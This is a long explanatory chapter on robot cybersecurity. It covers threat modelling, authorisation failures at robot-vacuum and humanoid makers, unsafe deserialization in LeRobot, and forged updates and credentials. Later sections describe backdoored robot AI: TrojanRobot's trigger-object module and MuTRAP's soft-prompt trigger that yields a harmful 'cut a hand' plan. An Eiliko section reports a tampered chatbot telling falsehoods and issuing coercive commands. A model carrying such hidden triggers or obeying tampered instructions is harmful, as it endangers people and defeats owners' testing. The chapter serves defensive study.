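Two of the five zones are therefore on the supply side, which Nagaraja and colleagues leave out. However, the diagram shows the arm as a single zone, even though customers can add and swap joints. According to the table of threats, nothing verified a new joint, so someone could plug in a counterfeit. There is a trust boundary at every connector inside that zone.

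Alias Robotics, which analysed the arm, defines an attack surface as a trust boundary plus a direction from which someone could attack. The direction matters because the two sides of a boundary rarely face the same threats. For example, an attacker who controls MARA's update server could replace the arm's software, while one who controls an arm could try to break into the server that updates all the other arms.

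Factories often use different terms for this, taken from IEC 62443, a family of international standards for industrial control system security. A zone is a group of equipment or software with the same security requirements, and a conduit is a group of communication channels that connects zones. Under part 3-2, engineers divide a plant into zones and conduits, assess the risks to each, and set a target security level. Level 1 protects against casual or accidental misuse, and level 4 against skilled attackers with extensive resources.

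Part 3-2 requires engineers to separate safety-related equipment from the rest, or else treat the whole zone as safety-related. It also recommends separate zones for wireless devices, devices that connect only temporarily, and devices that connect through outside networks. These rules suit a plant full of fixed machines, but a mobile robot with a cloud planner and a maintenance link fits nearly all of these categories at once. Its designers therefore have to divide the robot itself into zones.

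The link between the edge server and the cloud planner would be a conduit. Securing the link wouldn't make the plans safe, but Part 3-3 of the standard also requires a control system to check the syntax and content of any input that directly affects its actions, which seems to include a plan from a language model. Judging a free-form plan is much harder than checking that a valve setting is within range.

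### Sorting threats by layer

A robot's security can also be divided by function. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), in *SoK: Cybersecurity Assessment of Humanoid Ecosystem*, take this approach. ("SoK" stands for "systematization of knowledge", a common label for surveys in computer security.) They searched for work on the security of humanoid and service robots, narrowed 530 papers down to 89, and sorted the 39 attacks and 35 defences they found into seven layers:

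1. physical, meaning motors, power and structure
2. sensing and perception
3. data processing, including the fast control loops
4. middleware, such as ROS 2 and DDS
5. decision-making
6. application, meaning task scripts, programming interfaces and updates
7. social interface, meaning speech, gesture and other contact with people

Decision-making has the most entries, with 11 attacks and 7 defences. Surve and colleagues argue that threats cluster in these layers because robots are built that way, not because researchers specialise along the same lines. That may be true, but they derived the layers from the same papers they then sorted into them, so the papers were likely to fit well.

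Layers can reveal dependencies that involve no messages. In one experiment the survey describes, programs competing for a processor delayed the balance loop of a small humanoid, which normally ran 1,000 times a second, and the robot fell over. A tampered wireless charger can also overheat or overcharge a battery, and might make the robot's computers restart. A data flow diagram would probably show neither problem, especially if it shows the whole robot as a single circle.

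The layers also make it easier to see when a defence is too slow for the control loops it protects. Surve and colleagues point out that an intrusion detector that takes a few seconds may be fine in an office, but on a walking robot it would be too slow to prevent a fall and could only help explain it afterwards.

However, layers don't show who controls what. A cloud planner and a vision-language-action model on the robot both belong to the decision-making layer, even if different companies run them. The survey also splits the maintenance link across layers, putting malicious updates under decision-making and attacks on the system that builds those updates under application. Layers are therefore a poor way to find trust boundaries but a useful check afterwards, because an analyst can go through all seven and ask whether the diagram covers each one.

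### The warehouse's maintenance link

A network diagram shows the warehouse's maintenance link as a line from the maker's server to the robot's computer. A data flow diagram must also show what is at each end. The maker has a system that builds software, a server that stores updates, a collection of logs, and technicians. The robot has a program that installs updates, a remote login service, and files that its other programs load when they start.

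Three data flows pass from one party's control to another's: incoming updates, outgoing logs, and remote sessions, which carry data both ways. Asking the six questions about each flow produces at least one finding.

- **Spoofing:** the robot might accept an update from a server that poses as the maker's.
- **Tampering:** someone could alter an update on its way to the robot, or earlier, in the maker's build system.
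- **Repudiation:** after a bad update, the maker and the warehouse might disagree about who approved it, with no reliable record to settle the matter.
- **Information disclosure:** the logs could reveal the layout of the building and when people work there.
- **Denial of service:** an attacker who blocks updates can keep the robot on software with a known flaw.
- **Elevation of privilege:** a technician who connects to read the logs might also be able to change how the robot moves.

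Moulard and colleagues give each threat to a robot's software delivery a score out of 15. A fake update server and an altered update each get 14, while copying or blocking an update gets 12.

The rule that every store needs a reader implies that if logs flow to the maker, someone or something there must read them. The maker's engineers might notice repeated wheel slips in the logs and change the driving software for every customer. A compromised robot that sent false logs could then influence the software on robots in other warehouses. The maker therefore needs to check the logs it receives, even though they carry no commands.

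As with the joint limits, the trust boundary inside the robot is at a file. Suppose the warehouse's safety manager limits the robot to one metre per second by editing a settings file. The maker's update program can overwrite the same file, and the navigation software reads it whenever the robot starts. The data flow diagram shows the file as a store that two different companies can write to and that the software driving the wheels reads. A network diagram would miss this boundary because all of this happens on one computer, which it would show as a single box.

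A firewall can't guard that boundary, because nothing crosses a network between the update program and the navigation software. An update might also change the speed limit on Monday but not take effect until the robot restarts on Thursday, when its network traffic would look normal. The warehouse and the maker have to agree on which of them may set the limit, and something on the robot has to enforce their decision.

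If the update program can also write to the safety-rated controller's settings, a single bad update could change both the robot's behaviour and the limits meant to contain it. The warehouse can't tell from the diagram whether this is possible, but drawing the arrow is a good way to get someone to ask the maker.

### Which threats on the list are real

A common and fair objection to this method is that it produces long lists of things that could go wrong without showing which are feasible or likely. Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, write that STRIDE tends to produce many threats, many of which analysts later discard as low risk. In Microsoft's *threat modeling from the front lines* (2012), the team goes through the list in a separate step to decide which threats are a real risk.

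Nobody seems to know how well people judge whether a listed threat is real. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024), the plan for an experiment on the question, found that none of the earlier experiments it reviewed had looked at how to help people make that judgment.

One remedy is to start with the most important assets. Tuma and colleagues compared two teams of automotive experts, seven people in all, who analysed a system for updating a vehicle's software through a phone app. That system closely resembles the warehouse's maintenance link. One team used ordinary STRIDE and ranked its threats at the end. The other first decided which assets mattered most and looked only for threats to those. The second team found twice as many high-priority threats and discussed their feasibility in more detail, while the first found more medium and low ones and finished early.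 With only one team per method, the difference could easily be due to the people rather than the methods.

Scoring threats is another remedy, but the scores can look more precise than they are. Moulard and colleagues rate each threat from 1 to 3 on damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, then add the five ratings. At least eight threats get the maximum of 15, including altering a message between components, plugging into a debug port and an honest user misconfiguring the robot. The scores would not help an owner with money to fix only one of these threats decide which to fix.

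Surve and colleagues use a more elaborate calculation. They multiply each attack's likelihood by its impact to get a severity. Each defence gets an effective coverage *e*, which is how well it works against that attack multiplied by how fully the robot implements it. They combine the defences as follows:

total coverage = 1 − (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) … (1 − e₃₅)

Two defences that each cover half of an attack would together cover 75% of it. A robot's final score is its average coverage across attacks, with severe attacks counting for more. Digit scored 79.5%, Unitree's G1 EDU 48.9% and SoftBank's Pepper 39.9%.

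The formula assumes that the defences fail independently. If both of those half-defences rely on the same stolen key, they may fail together, which would make the 75% too optimistic. The likelihoods are also partly guesswork, since Surve and colleagues knew of no major publicly documented attack on a humanoid and assessed the three robots from datasheets and other public documents. The results changed little when they varied the inputs at random by up to 25%, but that test doesn't cover a guess that is off by a factor of ten. They warn that a simple robot may score well just because it has fewer parts to attack, and recommend using the scores mainly to find weak spots within one robot.

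The best answer to the objection is to test the threats on the robot. Alias Robotics did this with the MARA arm, starting from the threat model, and found 27 vulnerabilities: 2 critical, 6 high, 13 medium and 6 low. One threat in the model was that a program could order a joint to move beyond its physical limits. The testers found that the joints' software did not properly enforce those limits, and Acutronic fixed it. The testers also confirmed another threat in the model, that flooding a joint with messages could crash its software.

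That is decent evidence that the lists identify real problems, but it can't show how much they miss, because the testers started from the threats already listed. Hernan and colleagues concede that parts that are safe on their own may not be safe once connected, and that there is no established way to measure how good a threat model is.

A robot's designers can usually work out which data flows can move the arm or the wheels, even if they don't know who will attack or how. They can use this to decide what to test first. In the warehouse, they would test plans, wireless commands and software updates before outgoing logs, even without estimating how likely an attack on each one is.

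## Checking who sent a command and what they may do

A server can correctly identify who sent a command and still pass on one the sender had no right to give. In 2026, researchers found this fault at two robot vacuum makers, DJI and SharkNinja. Both companies' servers checked that a sender was a genuine customer or vacuum, but not that the sender had any right to access the vacuum receiving the command.

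Authentication and authorisation take different inputs:

- authentication: credential → principal, or reject
- authorisation: (principal, action, robot) → allow or refuse

A credential is whatever a sender uses to prove its identity, such as a password or a secret key. Authentication, which checks that identity, usually happens once, when a connection opens, but authorisation, which checks what the sender may do, has to happen for every command. A customer may be allowed to stop one robot but not another, or to stop a robot but not replace its software. If the server doesn't check which robot the customer may command, any customer can command every robot the server can reach.

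### From a phone to a robot

Suppose the warehouse's supervisor is at home and sees in the maker's phone app that the robot has stopped in an aisle with a low battery. The supervisor taps "return to dock". The phone normally can't connect directly to the robot, because the warehouse's firewall blocks connections from outside. Instead, the robot connects to the maker's cloud and keeps that connection open, so the cloud can pass the command to it.

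1. The supervisor logs in. The maker's account service checks the password and gives the app a token, a string that is hard to forge and that the app attaches to every later request. The token stands for the supervisor's account until it expires or the maker cancels it.
2. The app sends the maker's cloud the command, the token and the robot's serial number.
3. The cloud checks that the token is valid. It then looks up whether this account may send this command to this robot. The lookup matters because the app supplied the serial number, and a dishonest app could supply someone else's.
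4. The cloud hands the command to a message broker, a server that forwards each message to the devices that have subscribed to its topic. Topics work much as they do in ROS 2, except that every message passes through the broker. Each robot normally has its own topic for commands.
5. The robot has already identified itself to the broker with a device certificate. This is a file that ties the robot's identity to a public key, with a signature from an authority the broker accepts. The robot holds the matching private key and proves it by signing some data when the connection opens, so the key itself never has to leave the robot.
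6. The broker consults the policy for that certificate, which lists the topics the robot may read and the topics it may write to. If the policy allows the robot to read the command topic, the broker delivers the message.
7. The robot drives to its dock and reports back on another topic.

The robot usually can't tell who asked for the command, so it relies on the cloud to do the checks in steps 3 and 6 properly. The maker's servers are therefore part of the robot's trusted computing base, even though they may be on another continent.

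A sensible set of permissions for the warehouse robot might look like this:

| Who connects | What they may do | To which robots |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor's account | Start, stop, send to the dock | The warehouse's own |
| The robot's certificate | Read commands, report status | Itself |
| A technician at the maker | Read logs, open a remote session | One with an open support case |
| The maker's update service | Deliver software | Every robot of that model |

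The robot's certificate has the narrowest permissions in the table because its private key is inside a machine that any customer can take apart. A special chip can make the key harder to extract, but a maker should still expect somebody to extract it eventually. With the permissions above, a thief who does so can only impersonate a robot they already have.

### What encryption leaves open

In February 2026, software engineer Sammy Azdoufal used an AI coding assistant to work out how his new DJI Romo vacuum communicated, so that he could steer it with a PlayStation controller. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* that DJI's servers accepted his token as proof that he owned nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. The flaw exposed camera pictures, sound and floor plans from other people's homes.

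DJI responded that it had always encrypted the connections, but encryption could not keep Azdoufal out because he was a party to one of them. In a passage quoted by Secure IoT House, he explained that a broker with no rules for individual topics lets any logged-in client read messages from every device.

DJI later acknowledged a fault in how its servers validated permissions and issued patches on 8 and 10 February, according to Malwarebytes' *Hobby coder accidentally creates vacuum robot army*. A spokesperson had first told The Verge that DJI fixed the flaw the week before, but about half an hour later Azdoufal showed thousands of vacuums still reporting in, including the journalist's own. A maker's announcement of a fix is better evidence when the person who found the flaw agrees that it is fixed.

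### Shark: a valid certificate with too much reach

SharkNinja gave its device certificates overly broad permissions. A researcher who publishes as tokay0 took apart a Shark vacuum and extracted its certificate and key. Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) explains that the certificate allowed its holder to read from and write to the topics of any Shark device in the same region of Amazon's cloud, where SharkNinja ran its broker. The broker correctly recognised a genuine Shark vacuum, but its policy let that vacuum send commands to all the others in the region.

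Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that the researcher tested this on only two vacuums, both bought for the purpose. The certificate from one was enough to take control of the other, a different model, and watch through its camera. On vacuums with the right hardware, an attacker could also have read the stored map of the home and the Wi-Fi password.

The much larger numbers in the headlines come from watching the broker's traffic in one region for 24 hours. Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* reports 1,517,605 different serial numbers and says that 673,816 of those vacuums, or 44%, replied to a command probe. Vacuum Wars' *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026) more cautiously says that they gave a response associated with the command feature, which the researcher took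 as a sign that they supported the feature. Both say that the researcher did not test or compromise those vacuums.

The figure of about 674,000 is a reasonable estimate of how many vacuums an attacker could probably have commanded, because the excessive permission covered every Shark device in the region and the attack had worked from one model to another. But some of those vacuums may have run software that would have rejected the command. The figure also covers only one region. There may have been more exposed vacuums elsewhere, but an attacker would have needed a separate certificate to reach them, because certificates worked only in their own region.

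Edwin Shuttleworth, a penetration tester (someone who tests security by attacking systems with permission), called the Shark vacuum flaw "a classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure" in Rogerson (2026), *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*. it4sec's *Hack one Shark vacuum & control millions of them* instead emphasises hardware security and credentials stored on the device. Both are fair, but the permissions matter more, because narrower permissions would have made the first key nearly useless, while better hardware would have made it harder to get.

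SharkNinja fixed the flaw on 20 July, 141 days after the researcher reported it on 1 March. The company acknowledged the report on 12 March, and in early July it promised a fix by the 10th but missed that date. The researcher published a partial account on 13 July. SharkNinja says it has "completely addressed" the problem, and the researcher also lists it as patched. Because the mistake was in a policy on the company's servers, owners didn't have to install anything. Vacuum Wars found no public evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers.

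Unitree, which makes humanoid and four-legged robots, had a similar gap until July 2026. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., one of Unitree's cloud services did not check ownership, so anyone with an account could get the secret key to somebody else's robot.

### Energize Lab: changing what a robot says

Permissions also have to cover a robot's memory and settings. Energize Lab makes Eiliko, a small talking robot for children and adults that uses a language model for conversation. In October 2026 The Verge published an investigation of Eiliko with Azdoufal, the engineer who had found the DJI flaw. According to TechSpot's summary, *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026), Azdoufal could read 13 million conversations from what appeared to be the whole active fleet of about 68,000 robots, along with more than 31,000 profiles of children.

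The Verge checked this with a new robot. A reporter, whom LiFO's *Το ρομπότ που άκουγε τα μυστικά των παιδιών είχε 13 εκατομμύρια συνομιλίες* (2026) names as Sean Hollister, bought an Eiliko in August and talked to it for ten minutes the next day. Azdoufal had a complete transcript within minutes. This is a good test, because it rules out the possibility that Azdoufal had merely found an old copy of the data. (During the conversation the reporter asked whether the toy shared what it heard, and it answered, "Your secrets are safe with me.")

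Azdoufal then changed the same robot's memory and how its language model responded. The robot called the reporter Martha, told a false story about a car crash that had killed both parents, and argued that the Earth is flat. Some safeguards still worked, and the robot advised against getting into a stranger's car. In a later test, after further changes, it gave sexually explicit and coercive commands.

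The evidence is therefore strong that an outsider could read the fleet's data and change one robot. Azdoufal said an attacker could make similar changes to every Eiliko at once. That seems likely if the same servers hold every robot's memory behind the same checks, but nobody demonstrated it, and doing so would have meant tampering with toys in thousands of homes.

The reported effects could have come from a server that required no login, or from one that accepted any login without checking which robot it belonged to. Energize Lab would not answer questions about the exposed data, and as of mid-October it had not explained which was the case or said, as SharkNinja had, that it had fixed the problem.

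An Eiliko can't do much physical harm, but the maker of a warehouse robot could store the robot's standing instructions on its own servers in the same way. An attacker who could edit those instructions would not need to send movement commands, because the robot's own planner would produce the movements.

### Vision 60: a control page with no login

Armed forces and security teams use Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, a four-legged robot. On 27 July 2026 INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, published an advisory about three flaws in version 5.5.0 of the robot's mobile app. Víctor Manuel Charro García, Adrián Campazas Vega and Claudia Álvarez Aparicio found the flaws.

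According to INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), the first flaw let anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi open its administration page without logging in. That person could watch the cameras, steer the robot, manage its sensors and operate the emergency stop. There is a case for letting anyone nearby stop a robot, since a needless stop usually does less harm than a collision, but that argument doesn't extend to steering.

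The second flaw was that the robot accepted several control sessions at once without properly checking each app. Someone with a modified copy of the app could join while the real operator was connected, see the video and partly interact with the robot without the operator noticing. The third flaw was that messages between the operator and the robot lacked cryptographic protection, so an attacker on the local network could alter them, disconnect the operator and prevent the operator from regaining control.

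In effect, anyone on the robot's Wi-Fi had permission to command it. If the network has a password, that is weak authentication, because it shows only that someone knows the password, not who they are or whether they should be driving the robot.

INCIBE rates all three flaws as high severity, at 8.7, 7.7 and 8.7 out of 10. Its advisory describes what an attacker could do but not how the flaws were tested, so it is unclear how many robots the researchers tried or under what conditions. The advisory also reported no solution. OffSeq's *CVE-2025-41108* describes an earlier, similar authentication flaw in the same model, the Vision 60, published in October 2025, which also had no patch at the time.

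The Vision 60 flaws are worse than Shark's in that an attacker needed no credential beyond access to the Wi-Fi, and the robot is much more dangerous than a vacuum. But the attacker had to be on that robot's own network, so the flaws gave access to only one robot at a time, while the Shark flaw could have reached hundreds of thousands of homes from anywhere.

### How common these flaws are

The Robotic Hacking Community, which has ties to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a free public database on 2 December 2026. It collects security flaws that people have already disclosed in robots and drones, and in the AI software that such machines use. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports its first results, which use data up to 16 November. Of the 255 records specific to robots:

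- 167 (65.5%) describe flaws that an attacker could use over a network with no login and no action by the user
- 127 (49.8%) have confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% of the records for AI software
- 81 (31.8%) could have serious effects on physical safety, in the group's own judgment

VicOne, which sells security for robots, helped build the database. Its *As Robots Move Into Critical Missions* calls the Robotic Hacking Community "vendor-neutral", but the community's description of its robot-hacking village names the researchers behind VicOne's LAB R7 as the organisers. A company in this business benefits when robots look insecure. That doesn't make the counts wrong, and other people can check them because the database is open.

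A bigger problem is that the 65.5% is a share of disclosed flaws, not of robots, so it doesn't mean that two thirds of robots lack a login. To estimate how many do, researchers would have to inspect randomly chosen robots and record even those in which they found nothing. Existing records usually leave out robots that passed an inspection and robots that nobody has inspected.

Researchers tend to choose robots they can afford, or whose makers pay for reports. They also tend to find flaws that are easy to reach, such as an open network service, more readily than a subtle fault in a motor controller. One carelessly built product can add several records, as the Vision 60 did in a single day. Each record counts once, whether the flaw affects ten robots or a million.

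Some of these biases make robots look worse than they are, and others make them look better. A maker that discourages reports will have few records, and flaws in a company's own servers may never be recorded. When tokay0 published the Shark flaw, it had no number in CVE, the standard public list of security flaws, and the researcher says SharkNinja questioned whether it deserved one.

The figure of 167 also measures missing authentication better than missing authorisation. The Shark attacker needed a valid certificate, which would probably count as a form of login under the usual scoring rules. The flaw exposed about 674,000 vacuums, but it might not be counted among the 167 even if it were in the database.

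The figure for fixes also needs care, because the other 128 robot records only lack confirmed evidence of a fix, and some of those flaws may have been fixed. *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database*, a discussion on a robotics forum, quotes the CVE list's statement that it contains no information about fixes, so that information has to come from elsewhere. Repairs to AI software may simply be easier to confirm, because much of it is open source and anyone can see the corrected code. Still, the gap between 50% and 90% is large, and some robot flaws do stay open for months, as happened with the Vision 60.

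The database shows that missing logins are a recurring problem in robots, not just in the Vision 60, which is reason enough for a buyer to check for them. It doesn't measure how likely a given robot is to have one of these flaws.

### The case for central control

Makers have good reasons to route commands through their own cloud. Customers want to control their robots remotely. If a supervisor loses a phone, the maker can cancel the phone's token, and if a warehouse sells a robot, the maker can move it to the new owner's account. A technician can investigate a fault without travelling to the site.

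Central control also makes repairs much faster once the maker decides to act. SharkNinja corrected its policy for every vacuum at once. Tatar (2026) reported in *DJI Romo Robot Vacuum Security Flaw Allowed Remote Camera and Data Access* that DJI's patches went out automatically. A robot with no connection to its maker stays vulnerable until its owner hears about the flaw and installs an update, which many owners never do.

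However, one mistake on the maker's servers can affect every robot at once. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that an attacker takes over the servers behind a fleet of 68,000 robots. That averages 680 compromised robots a year, the same as if each robot had separate local controls with their own 1% chance of failure. But the separate failures would occur at a rate of about two a day, which the maker's support staff could handle. A server takeover would happen about once a century on average and affect all 68,000 robots together.

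The numbers are invented, and real chances would differ between the two designs. A maker's security team may well protect a server better than most owners protect a robot. Robots with separate controls also tend to run the same software and share its flaws, though an attacker would still have to reach each one. The comparison mainly shows that an average can hide the worst outcome. For a business that depends on its robots, losing all of them at once is much worse than losing one every few months.

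DJI and SharkNinja could narrow the permissions that caused the trouble without losing any of the benefits of central control, such as remote control, updates and support, and this is roughly what they did. A maker can deliver updates without letting one customer's vacuum send commands to another's. The makers' case therefore justifies having a central service, but not letting every customer's credential reach the whole fleet.

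The maker's access is harder to limit. The update service needs to reach every robot, and anyone who takes it over gets the same reach. Kevin Finisterre, a security researcher who has followed DJI for nearly a decade, pointed out that keeping data on servers in the United States doesn't stop DJI's employees in China, or anyone else with a valid token, from reading it. Permissions for individual devices protect customers from one another, but the maker writes them and can change them.

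Tom's Hardware reports growing interest in vacuums that work entirely offline. The maker can't reach such a vacuum, but the owner loses remote control and automatic repairs, and then has to make sure that the local controls require a login. For the warehouse, a middle option is to let the maker deliver updates and receive logs, but have the robot refuse movement commands from the maker's cloud unless someone on site has opened a support session. The supervisor could no longer send the robot to its dock from home, but that may matter little if somebody is usually in the building.

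## Data that is run as code: messages, updates and model files

Permissions limit which commands a sender may give. They offer little protection if the receiving computer runs the sender's data as code, because that code may be able to do things that no command allows. A computer stores both programs and data as numbers, so whether something is code depends on what the receiving software does with it.

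A robot can run someone else's code if its software unpacks a message in a way that lets the message start a program. It can also do so by installing a software update, which is meant to be run as code, from the wrong author. A model file is a less obvious case because it may contain only numbers that the robot's software multiplies and adds, but those numbers determine what the robot does with each picture or instruction.

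### LeRobot: robot and server could each take over the other

LeRobot, Hugging Face's open-source robotics platform, can split a robot's work between a policy server, which runs the model on a machine with a powerful graphics processor, and a client on the robot. Hugging Face's *Asynchronous Robot Inference* explains that the client sends its latest observation, carries on with the actions it already has, and adds new ones to the queue as they arrive. Otherwise the robot would stop and wait, for about 100 milliseconds at a time in an example with a model on a 2021 laptop. *Async Inference*, a guide from the robot-arm maker Trossen Robotics, recommends this arrangement for slow vision-language-action models.

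To send an observation, the client converts pictures and joint positions into bytes, and the server converts the bytes back. LeRobot used pickle for this, a format that comes with the Python programming language. A plain data format only describes values, such as six joint angles, but pickle data can also include the names of functions for the receiving computer to call, which is how pickle can rebuild almost any Python object. Whoever writes the bytes can therefore choose what the receiver runs. Python's documentation warns never to unpickle untrusted data.

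The link also had no login or encryption. According to *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC*, by the security company VulnCheck, an attacker who could reach the link over the network could run any code on the server or the client. VulnCheck rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10. The Hacker News (2026) reports that such servers tend to have elevated privileges and access to internal networks and datasets, so an attacker could gain much more than control of a robot arm.

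The flaw was unusually bad because both ends unpacked messages this way. The server was supposed to send only movements to the robot, and the robot only pictures and readings back. But a hostile server could run its own programs on the robot's computer, and a hostile robot could do the same to the server. If several robots shared a server, an attacker who took over one robot could reach the others through it.

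A login would have kept strangers out, but a compromised robot would still have had a valid login. Changing the format helps even then. OpenTau, which also connects robots to a model on a separate server, uses Protocol Buffers, a format in which a message can only fill in fields that the developers defined. A hostile server could still send dangerous movements, but the format itself gives it no way to start a program on the robot. (This protection disappears if a developer puts pickled data inside one of the fields.)

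A researcher with the alias chenpinji reported the flaw in December 2025, and in January the LeRobot team replied that this part of the code was experimental and needed an almost complete rewrite. Valentin Lobstein of VulnCheck found the flaw independently and confirmed it on version 0.4.3. It entered the public CVE list on 23 April 2026 as CVE-2026-25874. MITRE's *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* (2026) includes an assessment that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, made the next day. CISA noted that a proof of concept existed and that attackers could automate the attack, but did not list the flaw as under active attack.

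Lobstein pointed out that Hugging Face itself had created Safetensors, a safer format for model files, because of the dangers of pickle. LeRobot's code also contained comments that made an automated security checker ignore the risky lines. Steven Palma, the project's technical lead, said that LeRobot had mainly been a research and prototyping tool, so security in deployment had not been a strong focus. That is reasonable for an arm on an isolated laboratory network, but Palma also expected more people to use LeRobot in production.

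It is less clear whether the flaw is fixed. Versions up to 0.5.1 were vulnerable, and the maintainers planned a fix for 0.6.0. Hugging Face's *LeRobot v0.6.0* (2026) announced that version on 7 July and mentioned hundreds of bug fixes, but not this one. OSV's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, still listed 0.5.1 as the last affected version on 16 July and named no fixed version. The entry would look the same whether 0.6.0 contained the fix or nobody had checked it. An owner who upgrades should confirm that the new code no longer unpickles network messages.

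### Unitree: updates that other people could alter

A robot is supposed to run the updates it receives, so it needs to check that each one came from the maker and that nobody has changed it since. Unitree relied on encryption for this. NVD (2026), the US government's vulnerability database, lists the resulting flaw as CVE-2026-1442. Attackers could obtain the key material that protected the updates and alter an update, and the robot would accept it. The flaw appeared to affect every robot Unitree offered as of 26 February 2026.

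Encryption is a poor way to prove where an update came from. In many schemes the same secret key encrypts and decrypts a file, so a robot that can decrypt an update also holds the key needed to forge one. With a digital signature, the maker signs the update with a private key that never has to leave the company, and the robot checks the signature with a public key that cannot be used for signing.

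According to NVD, at the time it published the record, nobody had publicly documented a way to put an altered update on a robot without the owner's knowledge. An attacker could make a package that the robot would accept, but they would still have to deliver it, perhaps by taking over the update server or getting access to the robot itself. The same weakness could help owners run their own software on their robots.

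### A security package that copied the keys

SROS 2 is the set of tools engineers use to set up ROS 2's security features. It creates the keys, certificates and permission files that a robot's nodes use to recognise one another. In *Supply Chain Exploitation of Secure ROS 2 Systems*, Sakib, Martinez and colleagues (2025) built a tampered version of the SROS 2 package, like one a malicious third-party distributor might offer. The tools looked and worked as usual, but they secretly sent the attacker a copy of any credentials an engineer created.

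The researchers tried this on Quanser's QCar2, a self-driving research car, while it drove a route with four stop signs. Before the theft, SROS 2 prevented the attacker's computer, which was on the same network, from seeing any of the car's protected topics. With the stolen credentials, the computer was accepted as a genuine node. ROS 2 allows several nodes to publish on one topic, and the attacker overrode the real messages by sending forged ones more often.

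| Forged message | What the car did |
|---|---|
| Speed command of zero | Braked although the way was clear |
| High speed command | Accelerated suddenly and crashed |
| Steering command | Turned sharply off its route |
| Stop sign closer than it really was | Stopped too early |
| Stop sign further away than it really was | Failed to stop |

Sakib and colleagues suggest that each node should check whether incoming values are physically plausible. That could catch an impossible speed, but it probably wouldn't have caught the last forgery in the table, because the forgery put the stop sign five metres away, which is a common distance.

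The experiment is good evidence that stolen credentials defeat SROS 2, but weaker evidence about how easily someone could steal them. The car had no general internet access, so the computer that collected the credentials was on the car's private network, where an outside distributor wouldn't normally have a computer. Sakib and colleagues made the package themselves and didn't test whether a working engineer would install it. They ran each forgery separately and report one outcome for each, without saying how many trials they ran.

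Official sources can be compromised too. In 2019 attackers broke into the build farm that Open Robotics ran to compile ROS packages, and Open Robotics had to replace its signing key. In 2024 researchers discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool included in many Linux systems. An engineer who avoids unknown distributors is safer but still depends on other people's build systems.

An attacker who can change the software around SROS 2 may not need to steal its keys. *Credential Masquerading and OpenSSL Spy* (2019) describes a spy process that exploits the encryption library under ROS 2's security features, and how an attacker could substitute different credentials by editing one unprotected settings file. The attack in *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) alters a message after a node has produced it but before SROS 2 protects it. SROS 2 then authenticates and encrypts the false message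 as usual. The receiver can correctly conclude that the message came from the robot's camera node and wasn't changed on the way, even though the image is false.

### TrojanRobot: a module that waits for an object

Gong and colleagues classify the tampered SROS 2 package as a problem in the robot's supporting software, and a model with hidden behaviour as a problem in the model itself. An engineer can sometimes check a package by rebuilding it from its published source code and comparing the result with the distributed version. This check is harder for a model, because few owners could afford to repeat the training that produced its numbers, and a second run would rarely produce exactly the same ones.

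*Robot Collapse* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack called TrojanRobot on robots that combine models from several suppliers. A language model plans the task and passes the names of objects to a vision model, which finds them in the camera image. The attacker supplies a module that sits between the two and is supposed to help the robot find things. It passes the names on unchanged unless a particular everyday object, such as a yellow CD, is in view. It can then swap two names, name the same object throughout so that nothing useful moves, or substitute a target the attacker has chosen.

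The first version used a small vision-language model that the researchers trained on 270 examples. The stronger version used a large general model with hidden standing instructions. Nobody had altered that model's weights, so someone who inspected only the weights would find nothing wrong.

In simulation, the three forms of the stronger attack succeeded 86% to 90% of the time on average, compared with 38% for the small model. On a real arm, over 18 everyday tasks and four vision models, the stronger attacks averaged 35% to 56% and the small model 17%. The robot completed 59% of ordinary tasks without the malicious module and 50% with the worst-performing version. Other versions caused little or no loss, so an owner testing the robot would have had little reason to suspect them.

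The averages hide large differences between vision models. With Qwen-VL-Max, the robot completed 89% of ordinary tasks, and the attack that substituted a target succeeded 83% of the time. With MiniGPT-v2, it completed 31% of ordinary tasks, and the same attack never worked. A robot that struggles with ordinary tasks also struggles to do what the attacker wants, so the low average attack success rate on the real arm may be less reassuring than it looks. Attacks like this could become more reliable as robots improve.

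The attack has limits too. The small model never responded correctly to the trigger when the camera viewed the scene at a steep angle. Wang and colleagues also report that the module can fail when it confuses similar-looking objects.

### MuTRAP: trigger words in a planner

*MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) hides the behaviour in a much smaller component, called a soft prompt. The robot in this study gets its plans from a general language model on a central server. A developer can adapt the model to kitchen work, for example, by training a soft prompt, which is a short series of numbers that goes in front of every request. In the paper's tests, it was equivalent to 64 word fragments. The model on the server does not change.

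If F is the model and P is the soft prompt, the attacker wants two results:

- F(P, task) = useful plan
- F(P, task, trigger word) = harmful plan

Training adjusts the soft prompt P to minimise the total error on requests with and without the trigger, so it also corrects odd behaviour when the trigger is absent. An owner who tests the robot only on ordinary requests is therefore checking behaviour that the attacker has already trained to look normal.

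Al Nahian and colleagues tested seven open models with two triggers each. The plans contained 97.3% to 100% of the harmful steps when a trigger was present, and 99.4% to 100% of plans had no harmful steps when it was absent. The first measure gives partial credit. In the main example, the harmful plan had three steps (find a knife, grab it, cut a hand), and a plan with two of them scored two thirds. A score of 97.3% still means that at least about 92% of the plans contained all three.

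The attacked models also remained useful. The researchers ran six household tasks in a simulator, using plans from five of the models. Average success ranged from 37.4% to 68.8% for clean versions and from 44.5% to 70.7% for attacked ones. Success rates on individual tasks changed a lot in both directions. One model's success at a computer task fell from 96.9% to 61.5%, while its success at turning on the television rose from 4.7% to 50.8%. An owner without a clean copy to compare couldn't tell whether such results were suspicious.

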